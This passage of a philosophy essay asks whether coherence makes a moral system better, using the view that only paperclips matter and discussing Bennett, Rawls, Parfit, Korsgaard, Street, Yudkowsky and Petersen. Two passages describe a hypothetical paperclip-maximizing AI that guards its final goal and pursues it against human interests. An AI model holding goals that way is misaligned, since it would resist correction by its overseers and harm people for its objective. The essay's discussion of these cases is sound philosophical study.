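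Hare's belief is more plausible for pain than for ideals. Someone who feels no aversion to the thought of being burned has perhaps not understood what burning is like. But a slight aversion will not stop a fanatic, and Hare's argument requires the fanatic's aversion to be as strong as the victim's.

Suppose the Nazi's neighbour is hiding a Jewish family in her attic. She believes that lying is always wrong, but also that she does nothing wrong when she tells the police the house is empty. Her moral views contradict each other, so on the strict reading his consistent views are better. He also passes a further test by applying his principle to himself. Someone who holds the paperclip view could pass it too, by agreeing that others should melt her down for the few grams of iron in her body.

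### Huckleberry Finn

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses a boy who is much better than his principles. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never harmed him and he is helping to deprive her of what he regards as her property. He is horrified when Jim says that he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them.

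Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend, and Huck feels sick but keeps paddling. Two men looking for escaped slaves then ask him the race of his companion on the raft. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't, and says that the man is white. He believes he has acted weakly and wickedly.

Bennett points out that all Huck's reasons count against helping Jim. Huck can argue from his principles about property and gratitude, but he has only a feeling in favour of helping. He never concludes that slavery is wrong, or that a person can't be stolen because nobody can own one. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) observes that a victory of sympathy over morality may be good, but it is also a victory of irrationality over reason.

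Bennett insists that sympathy is a feeling and not a judgement about what one ought to do, so Huck's moral judgements may all be consistent while his feelings pull against them. The story is therefore not quite a case of an incoherent moral system, but a small change makes it one. Suppose Huck comes to believe that he was right to help Jim, but still believes that it is always wrong to help a slave escape. His moral views have become inconsistent, so the strict reading implies that they have become worse. To most people they will seem to have become better, because he has made one decent judgement about slavery, and it gives him a reason to question the rest.

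Huck could restore consistency by giving up either his principle or his new judgement. He could also stop bothering about right and wrong, as he does in the novel, and do "whichever come handiest at the time", since he would then have no moral views to contradict each other. Bennett thinks this would be a mistake even for someone as kind as Huck, because principles help people to behave well when they are feeling mean or depressed. He would rather Huck had revised his principles in the light of his sympathies. But he doesn't think people should always follow their sympathies, since a mother may have to hand her sick child over to the doctor even when the child screams and clings to her.

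Bennett contrasts Huck with the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who argued that sinners deserve to suffer forever. Edwards reasoned that a punishment should be as bad as the crime. Because God is infinitely excellent, any crime against God is infinitely bad, and only infinite punishment is bad enough. He answered worries about pity by saying that people in heaven will not pity the damned, because they will know it isn't fitting.

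Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, seems to have suffered from some conflict between his principles and his sympathies, while Edwards apparently felt none. If coherence includes harmony between a person's principles and feelings, Edwards was more coherent than Huck or Himmler. Yet Bennett considers Edwards's morality the worst of the three.

A defender of the strict reading could say that we are wrong about Huck, Edwards and the neighbour with the attic. Bennett concedes that he can't prove his own morality is better than theirs, and says that by a "bad morality" he can only mean one whose principles he deeply disapproves of. But the strict reading also needs support, and it is much easier to doubt than the claim that Huck was right to protect Jim. The arguments from truth, guidance, fairness and avoiding pointless losses each give a person reasons to want coherence,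 but none of them shows that a coherent system is better however terrible its contents are.

These cases do not refute the pro tanto reading, on which coherence counts in a system's favour but can be outweighed. On that reading, the paperclip view deserves full credit for its coherence but may still be a very bad moral system.

The pro tanto reading also makes sense of bad people who are inconsistent. A camp guard might believe that every prisoner must die but think it right to spare one family, for no reason he could defend. This contradiction is a fault in his views, but anyone who opposes the killings will be glad he did not remove it by killing the family, and will say he should remove it by sparing everyone else.

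### Whether coherence matters if only paperclips do

The woman who holds the paperclip view may not want credit for her coherence. She can argue as follows:

1. Only paperclips matter.
2. Coherence is not a paperclip.
3. So coherence does not matter.

If this is right, even the pro tanto reading seems false, and anyone who relies on it has assumed that the paperclip view is mistaken.

One answer is that paperclips are a value within her moral system, whereas consistency is a standard that people apply to moral systems. Similarly, a film critic may think that only the acting matters in a film. If she writes that the lead actor was both superb and dreadful, she can't defend her review by saying that consistency is not a kind of acting, because her opinion was about what matters in films, not in reviews.

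But the paperclip view applies to everything, including reviews and moral systems. The woman can say that it matters which beliefs people hold only if their beliefs affect the number of paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a paperclip maximizer that thinks this way about its own goal. To decide whether it would be better to care about ecosystems instead, it has to work out which goal would lead to more paperclips, and usually the answer is to keep the goal it has. Then a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the maximizer and any paperclips it can find unless the maximizer changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The maximizer does so immediately, because the other machine has promised to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips in return.

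The woman should treat her beliefs the same way. Suppose a billionaire will make a million paperclips if the woman comes to believe both that only paperclips matter and that other things matter too. By her own view, she should try to hold both beliefs, perhaps with a hypnotist's help. So her view implies that it can be right to become inconsistent. Similarly, utilitarians should want people to hold contradictory beliefs if that would make everyone happier.

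However, the billionaire has given her a reason to *have* the two beliefs, not a reason to think both are true. If the hypnotist succeeds, there will be a million more paperclips, and the two beliefs will still contradict each other. The value of holding a belief is separate from its truth, and the paperclip view is only about value.

When the woman asserts that only paperclips matter, she relies on this difference, because the word "only" excludes the claim that other things matter. If nothing were wrong with accepting a claim together with its denial, we could agree that only paperclips matter and add that children matter too. She would have no grounds for complaint, and we would have no reason to regard her as an opponent.

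Her argument about coherence has the same problem. Someone who didn't mind contradictions could accept both of its premises and still insist that coherence matters. To rule this out, she has to assume that people who accept the premises may not reject the conclusion, which is a demand for consistency. Aristotle made a similar point against people who denied that contradictions are always false. He said that if they mean anything definite by their words, they already rely on the principle they are rejecting.

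She could try to give up consistency more selectively. Paraconsistent logics allow some contradictions to be accepted without accepting every claim, so she might say that contradictions are generally harmless but that "only paperclips matter" cannot be true together with its denial. She could then disagree with us. But she would still be relying on consistency in this dispute, and she would need to explain why contradictions are harmless elsewhere but not here.

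The reply shows that she needs some consistency to claim anything. She does not have to *value* it, just as a person has to follow grammar closely enough to be understood but need not care about grammar. A moral system can be consistent and still give consistency no value. She can also accept some weaker senses of the ranking claim. For instance, she may agree that a consistent system gives people clearer guidance, but add that clear guidance is worth having only when it leads to more paperclips.

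The reply does not work against a paperclip maximizer that makes no claims. It might print contradictory sentences if doing so got it more paperclips. It would need beliefs accurate enough for making paperclips, but that practical need gives it no reason to care about anything else.

The reply also does not show that the paperclip view is false. Someone who says that the moon is made of green cheese must deny that it is made entirely of rock, or she hasn't told us what she thinks it is made of. But the fact that she must deny this is not evidence about the moon. Every claim excludes its own denial, so if that counted against the claim that only paperclips matter, it would count equally against the claim that children matter.

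## What can be said against a consistent paperclip view

The obvious objection to the claim that only paperclips matter is that children matter too. Most people will find this sufficient, and they may be right. But someone who holds the paperclip view doesn't accept it, and because her view is consistent, her critics have to find a fault other than inconsistency.

Philosophers have suggested several answers to a consistent paperclip view that achieve different things. Showing that the view is false is different from changing the mind of the woman who holds it. She might refuse to read a sound argument, and a hypnotist might change her mind without showing that she was wrong. Some answers work only if moral realism is true, while others don't depend on it.

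### Starting from considered judgements

People who reply that children matter rely on a moral judgement they already hold. John Rawls built a method on such judgements in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person begins with her considered judgements, those she makes confidently when she is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle clashes with a judgement, she revises one or the other, continuing until they agree. Rawls called this state *reflective equilibrium*. He drew on Nelson Goodman, who wrote in 1955 that people justify rules of logic by the inferences they are willing to make, and those inferences by the rules.

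Norman Daniels argued in 1979 that a person's moral views should also fit her beliefs about other subjects, which makes the equilibrium *wide*. *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä 2022) describes Oona, who believes that hard work deserves a reward, that taxes should provide a good life for everyone, and that nobody is responsible for anything because determinism is true. A utilitarian principle fits her second and third beliefs but might require her to give up the first. A principle closer to Rawls's says that people may keep what they are entitled to under rules that help the worst off. To accept it, Oona has to settle for taxes that pay for education and healthcare, and to say that hard workers are *entitled* to a reward, whether or not they deserve one. She accepts those changes, partly because she is surer of her ethics than of her views on free will.

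The paperclip view does very badly by this method. Almost everyone judges that it would be wrong to kill a child for the iron in his blood, but the view implies that killing him would be right if it led to one more paperclip. Someone who accepted the view would have to give up nearly all her other moral judgements too, and would gain only simplicity.

However, a paperclip believer could also use the method of reflective equilibrium. Suppose her considered judgements are that twelve paperclips in a drawer are better than eleven, and that it would be terrible to melt one down to make part of a heart valve. She is calm and well informed, and she has nothing to gain, since she would let other people turn her into paperclips too. A single principle explains all her judgements, so she reaches reflective equilibrium quickly.

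Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's convictions don't become credible just because she holds them firmly and they fit together, since a set of fictions can fit together too. He later complained that the method seemed to be only a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Many defenders of the method now answer that some judgements have credibility of their own, which coherence can increase but can't create. Beisbart and Brun give this sort of answer in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024). If it is right, our judgements about children may have some credibility of their own that judgements about paperclips lack.

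But somebody has to decide which judgements are credible. Beisbart and Brun think a normal person's sense of what is credible is probably a fairly good guide, and point out that everyone who isn't a sceptic about justification has to assume something like this. The paperclip believer can make the same assumption about her own sense of what is credible.

If she learns that her judgements came from a hypnotist, then in wide equilibrium she has a reason to distrust them. She can reply that natural selection gave us many of ours. Kauppinen and Hirvelä endorse Enoch's answer that survival is good and pain is bad, so evolution pushed us in roughly the right direction. This answer uses moral beliefs to assess the causes of moral beliefs, though they think nobody can avoid doing so. But if we may answer this way, she can say that paperclips matter, so the hypnotist pushed her in the right direction.

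Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that someone could follow Rawls's method faultlessly and end up believing that she should kill people at random. They concluded that some starting judgements deserve no consideration, so the method isn't enough by itself. Yuri Cath replied that one or two terrible judgements would not survive the process, so someone would have to start with a whole set of them to reach such a belief. In Cath's view, it isn't obvious that this person would be unreasonable as well as very wrong. The same description seems to fit the imaginary paperclip believer, who has reasoned well from hopeless starting judgements.

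A real person would rarely begin there. She would probably have some ordinary judgements as well, and whether they counted could depend on the details of the method. In an example adapted from Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a woman considers ten choices between people and paperclips. In nine she is weakly inclined to put people first, and in the tenth she is certain that paperclips come first. If the method discards the judgements she isn't confident about, only the tenth is left, and the paperclip principle fits it perfectly. Knight thinks people should keep their less confident judgements and weigh them with the rest.

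Knight also thinks people should seek out experiences that might correct the biases of their upbringing, and that even a film about people with very different lives could help. A woman who grew up in a paperclip factory might spend a month on a children's ward. That could change her mind even if no argument would. (She could fairly ask us to spend a month in the factory, though few of us would expect to come back converted.)

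A person can use reflective equilibrium without being a moral realist. Rawls suggested setting the question of moral truth aside and studying the moral conceptions people would hold after reflection. Used this way, the method shows that most people are committed to rejecting the paperclip view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. A person who concludes that it is false, in more than the thin sense of "false", must also think that her considered judgements are a guide to moral facts.

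### Pain on a future Tuesday

Derek Parfit thought that someone could be coherent and well informed and still care about the wrong things. His example was a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on Monday he would rather have a very painful operation the next day than a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about pain or about who will suffer it. Parfit judged him irrational, because the fact that an agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

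A realist who agrees with Parfit can similarly say that a child's agony gives people a reason to stop it, and that the woman is mistaken if she denies this, however well the denial fits the rest of her views.

But the example may not show that a fully coherent person can make this kind of mistake. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes Sharon Street's discussion of the patient, whom Street calls Hortense. Hortense books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will try to cancel on the day, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Street describes her as "a person at war with herself". If Street is right, Hortense's plans conflict, and we can criticise her without claiming that pain on Tuesdays matters. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, thinks such sudden changes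 of preference complicate Parfit's example.

Street also imagines a coherent version of the man. Something in his psychology changes every seven days, so that on Tuesdays he feels pain but is as untroubled by it as the Buddha. Petersen replies that this man isn't so strange, because he always avoids the distress that pain usually causes, and on Tuesdays pain doesn't cause him any.

The paperclip view avoids these complications. The woman wants the same thing every day of the week, and no future self will try to undo her plans. If she is making a mistake, it must be a mistake about what matters. A realist can argue that she is:

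1. It is bad in itself for a child to be in agony.
2. If only paperclips matter, it is not bad in itself for a child to be in agony.
3. So it is not true that only paperclips matter.

The argument is valid, and if its first premise is true, the paperclip view is false. Almost everyone is surer of that premise than of anything the woman could say against it, and we can know something without being able to convince everyone else of it.

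But she rejects the premise, and the realist has little to add. Someone who doubts that the earth is round can watch ships disappear over the horizon or look at photographs from space, but someone who has seen a child in agony and still denies that it is bad has no further evidence to look at. The woman may also be a realist who thinks she can simply see that paperclips matter. Realism implies that she and her critic can't both be right, but it doesn't settle which of them is wrong. As Kelly and McGrath point out, when a subject has facts of this sort, no method is guaranteed to find them.

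An expressivist can accept the same three lines. The realist also explains the woman's error by saying that she has missed a fact about the child's pain.

### Whether agency is enough

Some philosophers have tried to find a premise that the woman can't reject. Petersen notes that if everyone who seeks a consistent way of acting thereby becomes ethical, a perfectly coherent agent will be ethical too. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gives what is probably the best-known argument for a conclusion of this kind. Simplified, it runs as follows:

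1. A person can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act.
2. To answer, she needs a description of herself under which she finds her life worth living. She might think of herself as a mother, a citizen or a servant of paperclips.
3. She could give up almost any of these identities, but she couldn't act for reasons without having some.
4. She needs them because she is human, meaning a creature that acts for reasons. So if she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must value her own humanity.
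5. Reasons are not private. If her humanity gives other people reasons, theirs gives reasons to her, so she must value humanity in everyone.

If this argument works, the woman refutes herself whenever she bends a piece of wire for a reason. She can object to the fourth step by saying that paperclips would matter even if nobody valued them. She has to be a reflective creature to notice this, but her reflection doesn't make it true, just as an astronomer needs eyes to see a star but his eyes don't produce its light. Korsgaard would answer that this sort of realism doesn't explain why paperclips give *her* a reason. The woman may think they give her one whether or not she values them.

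Allan Gibbard's response to Korsgaard raises a problem for the fifth step. He imagined an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and plans his whole life around it. Caligula may value his own ability to choose, since it makes him a better torturer. Korsgaard thinks that if a victim asks "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", her tormentor must hear a reason to stop. Caligula could understand the question perfectly well and answer that he would hate it, which is exactly why he does it to others.

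Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, likewise concludes that Korsgaard hasn't given enough support for her position. Even if every step of Korsgaard's argument is right, the woman could still ask, as Enoch does, why she should care about being an agent.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that a person has reason to do something if her fully rational self would want her to do it. Being fully rational includes having all the relevant information, having no false beliefs, and reasoning correctly, which includes trying to make one's desires more coherent and unified. Someone may acquire a new desire because it explains and justifies desires she already has, or lose an old one because it doesn't fit with the rest. Smith believed that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things to happen in any given circumstances.

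If Smith is right and fully rational people would all want children to be safe, the woman has a reason to protect children whatever she wants now. But it is hard to see how his procedure would change her desires. They are already unified, and more information would mostly teach her about making paperclips. Smith hoped that moral argument would produce agreement, and he pointed to some progress, such as the near-universal rejection of slavery. That progress took place among people who already had many desires in common, so it is weak evidence about what would happen to someone who had only ever cared about paperclips.

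The ideally coherent Caligula is an even bigger problem for Smith than for Korsgaard. Smith held that the idea of a reason assumes that fully rational people would agree. If Caligula could remain as he is after perfect reflection, fully rational people would not all agree, and by Smith's account nobody would have any moral reasons. The woman would then be wrong that people have reason to make paperclips, but we would also be wrong that they have reason not to torture.

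### Accepting that she makes no error by her own lights

Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula is possible and would have reason to torture people. Her constructivism is *Humean*, meaning that being a valuer doesn't commit anyone to particular moral values. Similarly, if the woman really cares only about paperclips and has made no mistake about how to get them, she has reason to make as many as she can. If she sees a child drowning in a pond, she may have no reason to help him, even if she would lose nothing by doing so.

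Most people find this hard to believe. In a 2009 article on Future Tuesday indifference, Street argues that it seems less incredible once we imagine such people in detail. The historical Caligula presumably wanted more than other people's pain, including safety and admiration. A Caligula who had none of those other wishes, or whose other wishes all fit perfectly with his cruelty, would be so unlike any human being that we should think of him as an alien. Ordinary cruel people are usually making mistakes by their own standards, so we shouldn't expect our reactions to them to be a reliable guide to him.

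If the paperclip believer loves her children and mourns her parents, she values much more than paperclips, and Street can say that she has misunderstood what matters to her. This criticism might change her mind, because it is based on things she cares about. It fails only if she has no such feelings or would willingly give them all up.

Even then, we don't have to stand aside. Our reasons come from our values, and her coherence gives us no reason to help her. We can still hate what she wants to do, lock up the furnace, and keep her away from schools.

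Street's position also conflicts with the woman's claim that nothing matters except making paperclips. That claim implies that nobody has reason to care about anything else. If reasons depend on each person's values, as Street holds, this is false, because most people's values give them other reasons. A Humean can therefore reject the paperclip view as a claim about everyone, while accepting something like it as a description of the woman's own reasons. But the Humean must also reject the claim that everyone has reason to protect children, since the woman may be an exception.

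This can make it seem that the woman and her critics don't really disagree, since she may be right about her reasons and they may be right about theirs. Barros, who defends a version of Street's view, thinks constructivists can manage this problem by adopting non-indexical contextualism. On this theory, a moral sentence makes the same claim whoever says it, but whether the claim counts as true depends on the speaker's standards. "Children matter" does not mean "children matter to me", so when the woman denies it, she denies exactly what her critics assert. Each side may still be right by its own standards. This preserves the disagreement, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants a theory on which the woman is wrong by every standard worth having.

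### Opposing her from within a moral outlook

An expressivist who opposes the paperclip view can say that it is false, that children matter, and that they would still matter if everyone came to care only about paperclips. If "false" is used in its thin sense, she is as entitled to say this as a realist is.

The woman may object that this is mere opposition. One side favors children and the other favors paperclips, like football crowds supporting different teams, and neither side has shown that the other is mistaken.

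The comparison with a football fan is unfair in one respect. A fan usually accepts that he would have supported another team if he had grown up in another town, and that this would have been fine. Someone who cares about children thinks she would have become a worse person if she had come to care only about paperclips. If someone asks her why it is wrong to melt children down, she will also give a reason that concerns the children rather than her own opposition.

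But the woman can say the same things about paperclips. She too thinks she would become worse if she stopped caring about them, and if asked why, she will talk about the paperclips. Expressivists have no further fact to appeal to that would make one of these speeches correct. They can call one of them correct, but in doing so they take a side again.

In 2007, Andy Egan raised a related difficulty for Simon Blackburn's account of moral error. Blackburn had suggested that when a person thinks one of her moral views might be mistaken, she is thinking that she might give it up if she improved, perhaps by learning more or becoming more sympathetic. Suppose her opposition to cruelty would survive every change she would regard as an improvement. On Egan's reading of Blackburn, she then can't make sense of the idea that it is mistaken. The paperclip view might be equally secure by the standards of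 the woman who holds it, but her opponent still calls it mistaken. Each must then think that she is immune to a kind of error that other people can make. Blackburn replied that a person can also wonder whether the changes she regards as improvements really are improvements.

I think the charge of mere opposition is accurate but less damaging than it sounds. The realist can't show the woman that she is mistaken either, and in practice both he and the expressivist will point to the child. Unlike the expressivist, the realist believes the woman has failed to recognise something. Anyone who finds the expressivist's answer inadequate probably wants that belief to be true, but the paperclip example gives no evidence that it is.

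### Minds that no argument can move

Several of these answers seem disappointing because the woman can hear them and keep her view. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of essays in 2008 that we shouldn't judge an argument by whether someone could hear it and remain unpersuaded. He reasoned that minds are physical systems, so for any argument that persuades one mind, there could be another mind that responds differently to the same words. No argument, whether about ethics, arithmetic or anything else, can therefore persuade every possible mind.

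He gives the example of creatures who expect the future to be unlike the past. The more often something has happened, the less they expect it to happen again. When told that this reasoning has always failed them, they take that as a sign that it is about to work. Nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow. Similarly, the woman's refusal to change her mind is no evidence that paperclips matter.

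His argument leaves open what does make her wrong. Yudkowsky answers that the word "right" already refers to the things people care about when they reason morally, such as life, happiness, freedom and fairness, and to how they would revise their views about these things. It doesn't refer to whatever anyone happens to want. If a pill made everybody crave paperclips, people would make a lot of paperclips, but it still wouldn't be right to make them out of children.

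Yudkowsky imagines a species whose members care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They have never worked out what makes a heap correct, but the correct sizes are the prime numbers. They may all admire a heap of 91 pebbles until someone arranges it into seven rows of thirteen. Their disputes have real answers, but the answers are about prime numbers. When they call a heap of 91 wrong and we see nothing wrong with it, they aren't disagreeing with us about morality. In the same way, a paperclip maximizer can know that killing people is wrong and not care, because it chooses what produces paperclips, which isn't what "right" means.

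This works better for the machine than for the woman, because she says that making paperclips *is* right. If she uses "right" as other people do, Yudkowsky can say that she is mistaken about what it applies to. If her word refers to something else, she has changed the subject, and what she says may be true. But when she says that we ought to melt down the children and we say that we ought not to, we seem to be arguing about the same thing. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons made a similar objection in the early 1990s to theories on which different communities' moral words refer to different natural properties.

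Wei Dai raised another difficulty in a short essay, *Morality Isn't Logical* (2012), written after Yudkowsky had described morality as a kind of logic. Dai pointed out that mathematicians can check whether an argument is a proof. If it is, and their system is consistent, they know that nobody will ever prove the opposite. But with moral arguments, people constantly find new ones that overturn the old, and nobody can tell when there are none left to find.

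Dai also worried that people might reach quite different moral conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order or mood. Someone who thinks about fairness for years may be moving at random between conclusions. Dai allowed that a person's moral thinking might be an algorithm that logicians could study, but thought the same was true of literary criticism. If different orders lead to different conclusions, it is unclear which conclusion Yudkowsky's "right" refers to.

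This is a serious problem for hard questions, such as how to compare a small happy population with an enormous one. I doubt it helps the paperclip view much. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but it clearly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. Likewise, human moral reflection might lead to many different conclusions, none of which is that only paperclips matter. If some order of arguments did lead an ordinary person to that conclusion, Yudkowsky would need a reason to say she had made a mistake.

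### What counts as a paperclip

Petersen questions the woman's assumption that everyone knows what a paperclip is, which her opponents have so far not challenged. He asks whether staples count, or C-clamps, or clips so flimsy they would snap at first use. He also asks about clips 20 nanometres long, clips in a computer simulation, and clips that could never hold paper because the machine that made them had turned all the paper into more clips.

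He is writing about a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, and he thinks these questions might lead it to ethics. His argument has six main steps:

1. Most goals, including "make as many paperclips as possible", are too vague to guide every choice, and nobody could settle all the details in advance.
2. So the machine must learn what its final goal is.
3. It can do this only by looking for the most coherent combination of possible goals, plans and beliefs about the world.
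4. Coherence requires it to cooperate with its future selves. Otherwise it would be like Hortense.
5. Software can copy, divide and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a distinct descendant. It must treat all its successors as part of one continuing project.
6. The project also extends into the past. The machine's designers belong to it, so the machine should take account of what they wanted.

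The designers presumably wanted paperclips that could hold paper, so the machine would aim to make useful ones. Even if its designer was a mad scientist, her goals grew out of other people's, and Petersen sees no sharp line between her project and theirs. The machine would end up trying to make everyone's goals cohere, which he thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

The third step is meant to solve an old puzzle. If someone changes a goal for a reason, the reason seems to come from a deeper goal, which must have been her final goal all along. If she changes it for no reason, she hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that coherence is a definite enough standard to guide such changes, but too formal to be a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to value warmth and company more than money, we think he has learned something about what is worth wanting, even if "happiness" was too vague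 for him to work this out in advance.

A critic can block the argument at several steps. They could avoid the first by specifying a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size. Petersen accepts that a machine with a goal this simple might still be intelligent, and that if so, "we would still be in serious trouble".

The critic could also accept that the goal is vague but deny that coherence favours useful paperclips. "Paperclips of any size" and "paperclips that can hold paper" are equally coherent goals. A machine that is unsure which is right may still make useless ones. Suppose a gram of steel makes one ordinary paperclip or a thousand microscopic ones, and the machine is 90% sure that microscopic ones don't count. The expected number of paperclips is 1 if it makes the ordinary one and 100 if it makes the microscopic ones, so it makes the microscopic ones.

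I think the sixth step is the weakest. A paperclip maximizer obviously has reason to care what its successors want, because that affects whether they will make paperclips. It can't change what its predecessors wanted, and it can understand their wishes without sharing them. Natural selection shaped humans to have descendants, somewhat as designers shape a machine, but people who learn this don't usually decide that they ought to have as many children as possible.

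One agent's goals can differ from another's without a sharp line between them. People can tell whether they are on top of a hill, even though there is no sharp line between the hill and the plain around it.

Petersen gives the whole argument about a 30% chance of being right. He doesn't calculate the figure, but the six steps would give about that result if they were independent and each had an 82% chance of being right. In *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), he calls his earlier paper the best comfort he could find and adds that it was "pretty cold".

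His first step may have more force against the woman than against a machine. If she says that microscopic clips don't count, we can ask why not. She might answer that they can't hold any paper. If we then ask why it matters whether paper stays together, she may answer that people want to read the pages in order. She would have discovered that she cared about paperclips because of what they do for people.

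This objection wouldn't show that every version of the paperclip view is false. She could avoid it by insisting that only the shape matters and giving exact measurements, but she would then have to say that a clip slightly too wide is worth nothing. If that strikes her as arbitrary, she has a reason to reconsider, even if she doesn't believe in moral facts.

| Answer | Does it show that the view is false? | Could it change the woman's mind? | Does it need moral realism? |
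|---|---|---|---|
| The view conflicts with considered judgements. | It gives most people reason to think so, if their judgements have some credibility of their own. | Yes, if she has ordinary moral judgements too. | Only if "false" has more than its thin sense |
| A child's agony is bad, whatever anyone thinks. | Yes, if that premise is true, but she rejects it. | Only if she comes to accept the premise | Yes, and usually robust realism |
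| Being a rational agent commits her to valuing people. | It would if the derivation worked, but a coherent Caligula seems possible. | Yes, if she accepted every step | Yes, in the broad sense, though not robust realism |
| Reasons depend on each person's values. | Yes, as a claim about everyone's reasons, though she may be right about her own | Only if she values other things or has misunderstood her values | No robust realism, but there are truths about reasons that depend on valuers |
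| The view is wrong, from within a moral outlook that values children. | In the thin sense of "false" | Perhaps, by changing how she feels | No |
| "Right" doesn't mean "produces paperclips". | Yes, if she uses "right" as other people do | Only if she shares enough of their standards | Yes, in the broad sense, since human values fix what "right" refers to |
| It is unclear what counts as a paperclip. | No, because she can define the word exactly | Yes, if she cares what paperclips are for | No |
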